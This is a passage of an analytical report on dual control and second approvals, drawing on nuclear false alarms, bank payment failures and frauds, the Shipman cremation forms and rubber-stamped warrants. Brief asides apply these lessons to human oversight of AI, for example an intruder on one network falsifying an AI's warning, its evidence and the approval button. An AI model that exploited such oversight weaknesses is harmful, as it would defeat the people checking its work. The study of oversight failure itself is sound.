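In 1980 the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine missiles sent data directly to four command posts. These were NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assessed warnings; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; and two Pentagon command centres, one of them a backup. Data from the other sensors went only to NORAD, which sent its analysis to the other three posts. When something looked like a possible attack, officers at the four posts held a conference call. They brought in more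 senior people if the threat persisted. Hart and Goldwater's figures show how rarely that happened:

| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior commanders as well | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | The President and all senior officials | 0 | 0 |

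One of the four threat assessments followed a real launch in March 1980, when Soviet forces fired four missiles during a submarine exercise. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) recorded that one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Two kinds of sensor can confirm that a missile exists, but not that it was fired at the United States.

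### The false alarms of 1979

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A radar in Oregon had detected what appeared to be a submarine-launched missile that would land about 150 nautical miles off the coast. In a memo he wrote that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom described hearing NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

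Under the rules, the duty officer at the Pentagon should have brought Brzezinski and the defence secretary into the call. He held back because no second radar had confirmed the track, and then the predicted time of impact passed. A second radar, being the same kind of sensor, could have shared some of the first one's errors. NORAD's stated confidence did not help, as Odom noted that another radar had reported a track with "high confidence" a few weeks earlier. That track was accurate, but the object was space debris.

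On 9 November a more convincing false alarm appeared on the screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. Test software that simulated a Soviet attack had fed its data into the live warning system. Ten fighters took off, and the President's airborne command post took off without him. Odom told Brzezinski that 250 missiles were on their way, then called again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone the President, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had not detected any launches. This account comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes Gates.

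The officers checked the warning directly against the sensors. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that neither the radars nor the satellites showed an attack. According to one Union of Concerned Scientists account, the check took six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD needed eight to become confident that there was no attack. Brzezinski believed that the President would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation, so the check may have taken longer than the time available for that decision.

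The incident is still named after the training tape that, according to newspapers, someone had loaded by mistake. The National Security Archive calls that story a distortion, because NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce exactly how the data had crossed into the live system. Blaming one careless employee would also have made the fault sound easier to fix.

### The faulty chip of 1980

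At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any launches. SAC's duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft about two minutes after the first warning and told them to start the engines. SAC's screen cleared and then showed land-based missiles, while a screen at the Pentagon showed another attack from submarines.

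A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false warning. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. The sensors and NORAD's analysis were working, but the equipment that sent out the results was not. NORAD's staff could not see what the other posts were receiving.

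Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts realised within minutes that the data were wrong. The officers had noticed three things:

- the sensors had detected no missiles;
- the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack;
- different command posts were receiving different numbers.

The last two clues worked only because the fault was random. The simulated attack in November was designed to look real, so its pattern would have been much harder to recognise as false. Only the first clue would have exposed both false alarms, and officers could use it because the sensor data reached them by a route that bypassed the faulty equipment.

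The officers did not believe the warning, but the alarm still took time to end. Declassified chronologies show that NORAD gave an all-clear about three minutes after the first warning, but SAC did not end its alert for another half hour. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way to ensure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference triggered further procedures, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was wrong.

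Three days later, NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault when the false warnings returned. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that officers did not escalate this alarm to a threat assessment. NORAD rejected it within about four minutes. SAC's crews still started their engines again, and SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack. After June, his orders under most conditions were to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. SAC already had this independent data but had not required anyone to check it before acting.

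Hart and Goldwater thought starting the engines was prudent, since crews could easily stop them and bombers on the ground were vulnerable. They concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war. But GAO, the audit office of Congress, testified to a committee in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The disagreement is partly about what counts as a harmless precaution. Journalists at the time asked whether Soviet officers who saw American forces go on alert might put their own on alert, and a defence official could not promise that they would not.

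The senators also worried that the officers might fail to respond to a real attack, and asked whether they would have recognised one if stray false data had come first. An enemy who could send such data might persuade the officers to dismiss the real warning.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he later put the odds at about even.

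Petrov had to decide before ground radar, his best second source, could confirm the satellite warning. Soviet radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, several minutes later. Staff who watched the satellites' images told him they could see no missiles, but his instructions gave priority to the computer. He said that he became certain the alarm was false only after about 23 minutes, when nothing had happened. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket motors, a mistake that radar would not have made.

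Petrov reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles. This was sensible, but it would have failed if the false report had shown a thousand. In *The President and the Bomb*, Wellerstein (2016) describes Petrov as an officer who departed from regulations to avoid escalation, and warns that nobody can rely on an improvised act of this kind.

Petrov may not have been the last barrier to war. In 2006 Russian diplomats said a decision to retaliate would have required confirmation from several systems, including the radars. They had an interest in making the Soviet system look safe, but their account is plausible. If it is right, Petrov spared his superiors a frightening quarter of an hour and possibly a bad decision made under pressure.

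### Hawaii's false alert

On 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a phone alert saying that a ballistic missile was heading for the islands and telling them to take shelter. No sensor had detected a missile. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced drill by playing a recorded warning, which included the word "exercise" but also the phrase "this is not a drill". One employee, who said he had heard only the second part, chose the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" when the software prompted him to confirm that he was sure.

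The software's question gave him no new information, since he was already sure. Some of his colleagues had understood that it was a drill, so any of them could probably have stopped him. The agency afterwards required two people to send any test or real alert. The rule suits that mistake because a colleague may have heard what the first person missed. It would not help if the military sent the agency a false warning, because both employees would rely on the same call.

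Within about three minutes of the alert, the agency had learned from the American military's Pacific Command that there was no missile, but it took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. Nobody had prepared a message for cancelling a false alert, and officials were unsure whether they needed federal approval to send one. The agency added a cancellation command as well as the two-person rule. The cancellation command may matter more, because confirming that an alert is false does little good until officials can tell the public.

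### Why the President needs no second approval

The United States requires two people to turn the launch keys, but the President alone can decide to use nuclear weapons. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a history on the website The President and the Bomb, traces this sole authority to President Truman. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. He feared that generals would use the bomb like any other weapon. In September 1948 the National Security Council made the President's sole authority formal policy.

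The original purpose was therefore to keep the decision away from the military, not to make it faster. The United States had even accepted a kind of second approval during the war, when the Quebec Agreement of 1943 barred it from using an atomic bomb against another country without British consent. The two governments weakened this requirement to a duty to consult and then dropped it in 1948.

The defence secretary only passes on a launch order and does not have to agree to it, though many people believe otherwise. Wellerstein argues that the whole system exists to enable the President, not to restrain him. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him.

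Proposals for change differ in how much power they would give the second person. Some members of Congress have wanted the President to obtain a declaration of war before using nuclear weapons first. Others have suggested that the defence secretary or another senior official should have to agree. Under Lewis and Tertrais's weaker proposal, the President would have to consult at least the vice president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff if time allowed, but none of them could veto the decision.

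Opponents of a veto argue first that it could take too long. If missiles are on their way and the President has only a few minutes, a second official may be asleep, out of reach or dead. This is a serious objection to requiring a second approval for retaliation during an attack. The objection is much weaker if the United States would be striking first, because the President would usually have had time to consider the strike.

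According to Wellerstein, the system cannot tolerate officers who question orders, for the sake of deterrence: an enemy might attack if it thought a second official would refuse to retaliate. But Lewis and Tertrais studied all nine nuclear-armed states and found no evidence that adversaries see countries that decide collectively as less credible. Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel all expect a prime minister to decide with others. Lewis and Tertrais's finding is reassuring but limited, because nobody knows how any of these governments would behave after a surprise attack, or what their enemies privately believe.

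A veto would not have solved the problem Odom faced in October 1979 either. He told Brzezinski that he could have put him and the President on the line at once, but that they "would have had only the uncertain data". A second approver looking at the same warning could ask whether a strike was wise or lawful, as a third officer might have done on B-59, but would still have to wait for another sensor to find out whether the attack was real.

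### What no unauthorised launch can prove

No American missile crew has launched a missile without authority in about 65 years. That record alone does not prove that the two-person rule works, although people often treat it as proof. Even if the chance of an unauthorized launch were 4.6% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 65 years, so the record cannot rule out a risk that high.

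The clean record is even weaker evidence that the second person prevented an unauthorised launch. If the chance of such a launch without the rule were 0.5% a year, there would still be a 72% chance of 65 years passing without one. A perfect rule would therefore make the clean record only 1.4 times as likely as a rule that does nothing.

A better measure would be the share of attempts that the rule stopped, but nobody outside the armed forces knows how many people have tried. If there were ten attempts, a rule that lets a quarter of attempts through would still have a 6% chance of stopping all ten. If nobody tried, the clean record is no evidence of how well the rule would stop an attempt, though the rule may have discouraged people from making one.

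Secrecy and poor records make incidents harder to count. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no log of false data produced by its own computers, although its staff guessed that the computers produced such data two or three times a year. The public did not learn of a similar false alarm on 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published a declassified memo in 2012. Odom's account of the October 1979 alarm remained classified until 2013.

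Coded locks, psychological screening and the requirement for a second launch vote also did much to reinforce the two-person rule. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) attributes the absence of a catastrophe mostly to conservative engineering. Designers relied on simple mechanical devices to prevent an accidental detonation and kept software out of them. Her explanation is credible, but it has the same problem as the case for two-person rules. All the safeguards operated together, so we cannot tell from the clean record how much each one contributed.

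The warning system provides more cases to study. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers assessed 147 possible threats to North America and never needed to bring the President into a missile attack conference. This is evidence that they could avoid a wrongful act. But none of the 147 was an attack, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have had the same record.

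## The incident record of dual control in banks

Pairs of bank employees approve payments every day, and losses usually show up in the bank's accounts. Failures of dual control are therefore easier to study in banks than in missile forces, and several became public in enough detail to show what each person did.

### What supervisors require

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the international minimum in its *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024). Banks must separate the work of committing the bank to a deal, paying out its money and keeping its accounts. The committee lists four examples of the four-eyes principle: segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. It also wants the staff who check this work to have enough expertise and authority to stand up to colleagues who bring in business.

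The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026) describes the parties to dual control as separate "entities (usually persons)". The word "usually" allows for a machine, but the committee does not explain how separate a machine would have to be from the other party.

American examiners work from more detailed manuals. The OCC's *Internal Control* (2001), a handbook for examiners of national banks, recommends two signatures on any transaction above a set limit. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, recommends in *Internal Routine and Controls* that a loan officer who makes a loan should neither pay out the money nor collect the repayments. It also recommends that two authorised people act before anyone changes certain important records.

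Besides a second approval, these supervisors expect banks to reconcile their accounts, which means comparing separate records of the same money, and to keep staff away from their jobs for two consecutive weeks. The FDIC considers these absences highly effective against embezzlement, because a thief usually has to be present to alter records and answer questions. It warns that most of the benefit disappears if nobody else does the absent person's work. It also suggests moving staff between jobs without telling them in advance.

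According to the FDIC, if people guard their keys and passwords carefully, "only collusion can bypass" dual control. The record of real failures is less reassuring:

| Why the approvals failed | Case | Amount | What exposed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared misunderstanding | Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders, 2020 | $894 million sent | A review the next day |
| Inattention | Citigroup's credit to a customer, 2024 | $81 trillion credited | A third employee who looked at account balances |
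| Collusion | Punjab National Bank, about 2011 to 2018 | About $2 billion in false guarantees | New staff after a manager retired |
| Coercion | Brink's-Mat, 1983, and Northern Bank, 2004 | About £26 million each | Nothing until the robbers had left |
| Stolen credentials | Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | $951 million requested, $101 million sent | Other banks |

### Three people and one misunderstood screen

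Citibank was the agent for lenders who had made a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest while some of them exchanged their share of the loan for a new one.

Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to do this, so staff entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. The interest would go to the lenders, and the principal would go to a "wash account" inside the bank.

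Staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal", to keep the principal from leaving the bank. A contractor in India filled in only the "principal" field. His supervisor checked the entry, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three believed that one field was enough. The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it did not show how much, and all three expected the interest to leave. Citibank sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money.

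Staff discovered the mistake in a routine review the next day and at first suspected a software fault. When Citibank asked for the money back, some lenders returned a total of about $385 million and the others refused, according to a case summary by Midpage (2022), a legal research service. In 2021 a federal judge, Jesse Furman, ruled that the others could keep the money because Revlon owed it to them, although the loan was not due for another three years. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2022. The ruling would have cost Citibank $500 million, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022).

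A fourth approver with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. Having a second employee enter the payment separately, as in the software system of Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, would not have helped either, because someone with the same misunderstanding would have filled in the same single field and the two entries would have matched.

The approvers needed to ask how much money would leave the bank that day. They could then have compared $894 million with the $7.8 million that Citibank meant to pay, without knowing anything about Flexcube's fields. The bank's written instructions also listed all three fields, so a checker who worked from them instead of from memory could have found the error.

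Furman suggested another check, by the people receiving the money. Faegre Drinker's *Banks Urged to Create Payment Notice Standards After $900M Transfer Error* (2021) describes his proposal that banks always send a notice a fixed time before a payment. A lender who received money without a matching notice would know that something was wrong. Lowenstein Sandler (2021), a law firm, adds that Citibank had checked its wire transfers rigorously but not its payment notices.

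The proposal would work best if the notice and the payment came from separate records. If staff generated both from the same faulty entry, the two would match despite the error. The recipient also has to be willing to question a payment that benefits them. Furman thought the lenders had good reason to believe the payment was intentional, because a bank as sophisticated as Citibank would be unlikely to send almost a billion dollars by accident. Citibank's reputation for careful checking made outsiders less likely to question its mistake.

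### Fifteen zeros

In April 2024 Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025) described the mistake in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, drawing on an internal account of the event and on people familiar with it.

In mid-March a screening system had blocked four payments, totalling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil because they might have violated sanctions. Staff soon cleared them, but the payments remained stuck in the bank's system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not. A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, approved it for processing at the start of the next working day.

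Ninety minutes after Citigroup posted the credit, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank.

This amount was nearly three times the yearly output of the American economy, so anyone could see it was wrong without understanding the software. An attentive second approver could have stopped it, so in this case adding another approver of the same kind might have helped. Inattention is the most likely explanation, though the people who spoke to Gandel and Franklin also blamed the cumbersome screen. A cheaper remedy would be a software limit that rejects impossible amounts every time.

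Citigroup told reporters that "a payment of this size could not actually have been executed", according to The Independent. That is plausible for $81 trillion, but it is little reassurance about smaller mistakes. If the employee had entered $280,000 instead of $280, the bank could easily have executed the payment, and the change in its balances would have been much harder to notice.

The third employee caught the mistake by looking at account balances rather than the payment form the approvers had checked. The form always showed a long row of zeros, so the zeros may have seemed normal to the approvers. The mistake affected the balances regardless of what anyone expected to see on the form. The bank also had time to correct it because the money had only moved between two of the bank's own accounts.

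### A branch that kept guarantees off the books

Citigroup's staff were trying to make the right payment, but at Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned bank in India, investigators accused the people who controlled the process of committing the fraud.

Punjab National Bank disclosed in February 2018 that one of its Mumbai branches had issued false letters of undertaking, which are promises to repay a customer's loan if the customer does not. The total eventually reached about $2 billion. Investigators accused a deputy manager and a junior clerk of issuing the letters from about 2011 for companies linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi and his uncle.

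In the alleged scheme, a company needed foreign currency to pay for imported gems. The branch guaranteed a loan to the company without taking the deposit or other security that the bank required. It sent the guarantee over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages, to an overseas branch of another Indian bank, which lent the money. When the loan fell due, the branch issued a new guarantee, and the company used the new loan to repay the old one.

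SWIFT messages at Punjab National Bank went through more than one employee, but that provided no protection if those employees were working together. The employees involved also left the guarantees out of the bank's main accounting system, which had no automatic link to SWIFT. The accounts therefore balanced, and an auditor who looked only at them would have found nothing wrong. The lending banks could confirm that the messages came from Punjab National Bank, but not that anyone had properly approved the guarantees.

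The deputy manager retired in 2017. In January 2018 the companies asked for new guarantees, and the staff now in charge asked them for a cash deposit covering the full amount. The companies replied that they had never had to provide one. When the staff looked for the earlier guarantees, they found no record of them in the accounting system.

A compulsory two-week absence should have led to the same kind of discovery about seven years earlier. The deputy manager had reportedly stayed at the branch far longer than the bank's rotation policy allowed. Checking SWIFT messages against the accounts daily could have exposed the first false guarantee within a day. India's central bank later set a deadline for banks to connect SWIFT to their accounting systems.

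Whether another approver could have helped depends partly on who chose that person. Suppose one employee in ten would join a fraud. If the bank assigns a checker at random, a dishonest manager has a 10% chance of getting a willing partner. If the manager can choose among 20 colleagues, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The manager still has to find that person without approaching someone who would report the attempt, but letting the maker choose the checker weakens the rule considerably. A randomly assigned checker may also be persuaded to act dishonestly, as reluctant partners were by other officials in the Munich bribery experiment.

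### When robbers threaten both key-holders

Dual control protects a vault against one dishonest employee, but an armed gang can threaten two honest ones. Pedersen describes two such robberies.

On 26 November 1983, shortly after 6:30 a.m., six masked men entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport. Two guards held keys to the vault, and each knew part of the combination. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over both guards and threatened to kill them until they opened the vault. The gang left with three tons of gold in 76 boxes and two boxes of diamonds.

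Another employee, who pretended to be a victim, had given the robbers a key to the front door, information about the alarm and the identities of the two guards. The rule stopped him from opening the vault and stealing the gold alone, but it failed because he could tell the robbers which guards to threaten.

In December 2004 a gang went to the homes of two employees of the Northern Bank in Belfast, an official and his supervisor, posing as police officers at the supervisor's house. They held the official's family hostage and kidnapped the supervisor's wife. The next day both employees went to work as usual with their vault keys. After their colleagues left at 6 p.m., the two men let the gang in, and the gang took £26.5 million over two hours. Pedersen calls only the Brink's-Mat vault a clear example of two-person control, because the Belfast vault may not have required two people to use their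 keys together.

These robberies contradict the FDIC's claim that only collusion can defeat careful key-holders. The two guards at Heathrow were not working with the gang, and nothing suggests they were careless with their keys. A third key-holder in the same building would have given the robbers one more person to threaten. If the vault had also required consent from someone at a distant office, the robbers would have found it much harder to reach everyone at the same moment. A time lock that no employee could override would also have made threats pointless outside opening hours, although robbers could still return during the day.

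No one discovered either theft in time to stop it. Much of the money stolen from the Northern Bank was in banknotes the bank had printed itself. The bank withdrew its larger notes and issued new ones in different colours, which made the stolen ones hard to spend. Brink's-Mat had no similar way to cancel the stolen gold, and most of it was never recovered.

### Bangladesh Bank's stolen logins

Thieves broke into the network of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and obtained the logins of staff who could create and approve SWIFT messages. They therefore did not need to persuade or threaten anyone who could approve a payment. American prosecutors later attributed the attack to hackers working for North Korea.

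On the night of 4 February 2016, thieves sent 35 payment orders, worth $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept an account. The New York Fed rejected the first versions because they lacked some routing details. The thieves corrected and resent them, and five payments worth $101 million went through.

The thieves' software altered the records in Dhaka and stopped a printer that normally made a paper copy of each message. Staff at first thought the printer had an ordinary fault. Friday was part of the weekend in Bangladesh, and the New York Fed was closed by the time staff understood what had happened. Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines, where four of the payments, worth $81 million, had gone. People withdrew most of that money before anyone froze it.

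The fifth payment, for $20 million, was going to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka. Deutsche Bank, which was passing it along, noticed that "foundation" was misspelled as "fandation" and asked Bangladesh Bank about it. Bangladesh Bank stopped the transfer and recovered the money.

The New York Fed held back the other 30 payments, worth about $850 million, largely by luck. Several named a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and "Jupiter" also appeared on a sanctions list in connection with an Iranian ship. The match led staff to examine the orders more closely, so the sanctions filter prevented most of the theft. Eight years later, a similar filter set off the events that led to Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake.

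If Bangladesh Bank had required another approver on the same network, the thieves would probably have needed to steal only one more password. Requiring an employee to confirm large payments by telephone, or on a device not connected to the network, would have been more useful. The New York Fed did send questions to Dhaka, but over SWIFT, and the staff did not see them in time. For the same reason, if an AI's warning, the supporting evidence and the approval button reach an operator over one network, an intruder in that network may be able to falsify all of them.

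A delay helps only if it comes before the irreversible step. Bangladesh Bank had a whole weekend to notice the theft, but the New York Fed had already sent the money, so the delay gave the thieves time to collect the cash. A pause before payment, with staff on duty to review the transfers, would have worked against them.

### Why the success rate is unknown

These cases show how dual control can fail, but not how often. They are well known because the sums were large and something eventually exposed them. Undiscovered frauds are missing, so the cases may also make later checks look more reliable than they are at catching what approvers miss.

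The Basel Committee expects banks to compile data on their operational losses, and its capital rules have sorted these losses into categories such as internal fraud, external fraud and processing mistakes. The categories do not show whether a second person approved the transaction. An older OCC guide links losses at some banks to poor reconciliation and to a failure to separate control of assets from record-keeping. This is a reason to take both precautions seriously, but nobody can calculate how much these weaknesses increased the risk of loss without knowing how many banks had them and lost nothing.

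Near misses would provide better evidence, but banks do not have to report them to regulators, so there is no comprehensive public data on how common they are. Gandel and Franklin saw an internal Citigroup report listing 10 cases in 2024, and 13 in 2023, in which the bank processed a wrong amount of at least $1 billion but recovered it. Former regulators and risk managers told them that near misses above $1 billion were unusual at American banks.

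Even a complete count of incidents would leave out the mistakes that approvers stopped, so it wouldn't show what share they caught. Suppose all 10 of Citigroup's near misses in 2024 had passed a second approver. There would be 10 near misses whether approvers had stopped another 990 mistakes of that size before processing, and so caught 99% of them, or had stopped only 10 and caught half.

Payment software can record every entry a checker sends back, so some of dual control's successes are documented. But there is no record if a checker points out an extra zero and the maker corrects it before submitting the entry. Thefts that the rule deters also go unrecorded, as with missile crews. Some recorded rejections are mistakes, because the payment was correct.

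A bank could measure part of this by inserting false payments into the checkers' queue, with a safeguard to stop any money from leaving, and counting how many they approve. The count would estimate how well they catch the kinds of mistakes the bank thought to plant. To test for the mistake in the Revlon case, the bank would have had to plant an entry with only one of the three fields filled in, so the test's designer would first have had to know that one was not enough.

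## Official inquiries into second signatures that became a formality

Inquiries and audits can sometimes show what approvers did before they signed, which a count of approvals cannot. Investigators question the signers, compare their forms with other records, or check computer timestamps. In several fields, they have found rubber-stamping, which means giving a required approval without examining what is approved.

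### The second doctor on the cremation form

Harold Shipman, a family doctor who worked mostly in Hyde, near Manchester, killed at least 215 patients over 24 years, usually with a lethal injection. Many of their families chose cremation. The law required a second doctor to sign before it could go ahead, because burning a body destroys evidence of a crime.

The rules had hardly changed since 1903. The doctor who had treated the patient gave the cause of death on Form B. A second doctor, who could not be a relative or partner of the first, made a "personal inquiry" and completed Form C. A third, the crematorium's medical referee, checked the forms and authorised the cremation. Form C included questions about whether the second doctor had examined the body, questioned the first doctor, and questioned anyone else, such as a nurse, a relative or a person present at the death. The law did not require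 a "yes" to any of them, and most crematoria insisted on a "yes" only to the first two.

The Shipman Inquiry's *Death Certification and the Investigation of Deaths by Coroners* (2003) describes how this worked in Hyde. Shipman visited the second doctor and gave a long, persuasive account of the patient's illness and death. The second doctor did not ask for the medical records, and often saw Form B only later, at the funeral director's premises, where they looked at the body. In the vast majority of cases they spoke to nobody else, so they made the check already primed by the murderer's account and had no other account to compare it with.

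Even the most careful examination of the body would have revealed nothing suspicious. The questions the doctors left out were more likely to raise suspicion, because Shipman often told the doctors one story and the family another, knowing that relatives never saw the forms. He claimed, for example, that the warden of Maureen Ward's sheltered housing had been present when she died. If asked, the warden would have said that Shipman had come to tell her of the death, and that she had seen Ward out and about earlier that day, apparently well.

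Some crematoria required the second doctor to question a third person. Darlington's referee had introduced the rule in about 1970 because he was dissatisfied with the information he was getting. Nearly all doctors complied when the form included this requirement, and they reported that relatives were happy to help. Most doctors questioned nobody when the form omitted it, even though they had the same training and fee, so the printed note made the difference. Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the Shipman Inquiry, thought that such a rule in Hyde would have deterred some of the killings and probably exposed Shipman eventually. Nobody can test that, but the difference between crematoria shows that doctors in Hyde would probably have questioned a third person if the form had required it.

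The Hyde doctors mostly regarded Form C as paperwork. Few doctors anywhere had thought they were supposed to consider whether a colleague had done wrong. The first doctor usually chose the second, who received £45.50 per form at the 2003 rate, so a doctor who looked too closely might lose the work to someone less conscientious. When Rajesh Patel, one of the Hyde doctors, remarked half jokingly on how often Shipman was present at a death, Shipman told him that younger doctors sent elderly patients to hospital because they could not be bothered to look after them at home.

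The medical referee added little scrutiny. Betty Hinchliffe authorised the cremation of 176 of Shipman's patients, 107 of whom he had killed. She never ordered an autopsy or referred a death to the coroner while in the post. She dealt with about 2,000 deaths a year, and the Shipman Inquiry concluded that she checked only whether the forms were in order. By the time the forms reached her, two doctors had agreed on the cause of death and a registrar had accepted it. The extra layers of review that Sah and Stiglitz recommend reduce errors only if each reviewer makes an independent judgement.

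Linda Reynolds, the doctor who raised the alarm, had signed 11 of Shipman's forms, and he had killed all 11 patients. None of the forms contained an obvious error or contradiction. But she noticed that she was signing forms more often than at her previous practice, where she had worked for 19 years, and that Shipman had been present at six of the 11 deaths. Her four colleagues rarely signed for any other doctor, so they had less to compare his cases with. Each also saw only about one in five of his forms, because they shared them. In March 1998, after a funeral director had raised similar concerns, Reynolds went to the coroner. The police found nothing, and Shipman killed three more people before his arrest.

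An operator who works on a rota and signs off an AI's conclusions one at a time could miss a pattern in the same way.

### Why the form survived and what replaced it

In 1971 an official committee under Norman Brodrick had already called Form C valueless. It recommended abolishing the form at once because it considered the risk of secret homicide negligible. The committee was right that the second signature achieved little, but Shipman, who began killing about four years later, showed that the risk was real. The British Medical Association and others opposed abolition, and the Home Office neither removed the form nor made it work.

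Replacing the second doctor's cremation form took another two decades. The Office for National Statistics' *Death Certification Reform* (2012) gave April 2014 as the expected start date for independent scrutiny of all deaths that coroners did not investigate, but the system did not become compulsory in England and Wales until September 2024. The government had already suspended the form during the Covid-19 pandemic and never brought it back.

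A medical examiner, a senior doctor who did not treat the patient, reviews the records, discusses the cause of death with the doctor who certified it, and gives the family a chance to ask questions or raise concerns. The system applies to burials as well as cremations. The certifying doctor no longer picks a friend to do the checking, and an examiner's office reviews deaths certified by many doctors, which makes an unusual one easier to spot. These changes address the faults that had helped Shipman. It is less certain that they would stop a similar murderer, because he also falsified medical records, and even an autopsy would probably have missed the cause of death unless it included drug tests.

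### Abortion forms signed in advance

The Abortion Act 1967 allows an abortion in Great Britain if two doctors each believe in good faith that the woman's case meets one of the legal grounds. They record this opinion on a form. Early in 2012 inspectors found that a doctor at one clinic had signed forms before anyone knew which women they would be for. The health secretary asked the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals in England, to look for the same practice elsewhere. Its inspectors visited 249 hospitals and clinics unannounced and found clear evidence of pre-signed forms at 14 NHS trusts.

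A doctor who signs a blank form before the patient arrives cannot have formed an opinion about her case. The signature will be there whether or not the case meets the legal grounds, so it provides no evidence that the case meets them. In terms of Bayes' rule, its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The inspectors could establish this without statistics because the forms were signed in advance.

They could not tell from the forms how much harm this had done, and their findings can be read in two ways. On one reading, the hospitals had disabled a safeguard. Parliament wanted two doctors to consider every case so that no doctor could approve an abortion alone. A second doctor who took the task seriously might notice that the case did not meet the legal grounds, or that somebody was pressuring the woman.

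On the other reading, the doctors were skipping a step that served no purpose. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee said in 2007 that it had seen no good evidence that the second signature protected women or doctors, at least in the first three months of pregnancy. Doctors approved almost all abortions on the ground that continuing the pregnancy would be a greater risk to the woman's physical or mental health than ending it. Many doctors believe this is true of nearly any unwanted early pregnancy. If they are right, nearly every early request qualifies, and a second doctor has hardly any mistakes to find.

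Doctors had also thought the cremation Form C pointless, and its history is a reason to be cautious about dismissing the second signature on the abortion form. But Form C was supposed to uncover the true cause of death, while the second doctor on the abortion form applies a very broad legal test, so people who disagree about whether that signature matters may be disagreeing about the law. Whether or not it matters, pre-signing left a false record that two doctors had considered the case.

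### Three minutes for a search warrant

Police in the United States usually need a warrant to search a home. An officer swears a written statement, and a judge decides whether it shows probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the search will find evidence of a crime. The suspect does not know about the application, so nobody argues against it.

*Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), the largest study of this process, examined 33,465 warrant applications that police in Utah submitted electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. Nearly 120 judges reviewed the applications and approved over 93% on the first attempt and 98% eventually. The computer recorded when the judge opened each application and when they decided on it. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less.

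The approval rate alone does not prove rubber-stamping. Two courts could each approve 98 of every 100 search applications for different reasons. In the first, the police prepare their cases well, 98 applications are justified, and the judge rejects the other two. In the second, only 80 are justified, but the judge approves 98% without regard to their content, including about 20 unjustified searches. Telling the two apart requires knowing how often each judge approves an unjustified application.

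A high approval rate can also have innocent causes. Probable cause is a low standard, and officers who know what judges expect may drop their weakest cases. The gap between 93% and 98% means judges sent back about five in every 100 applications before approving them. De Figueiredo and colleagues say these revisions count against the idea that judges rubber-stamp everything.

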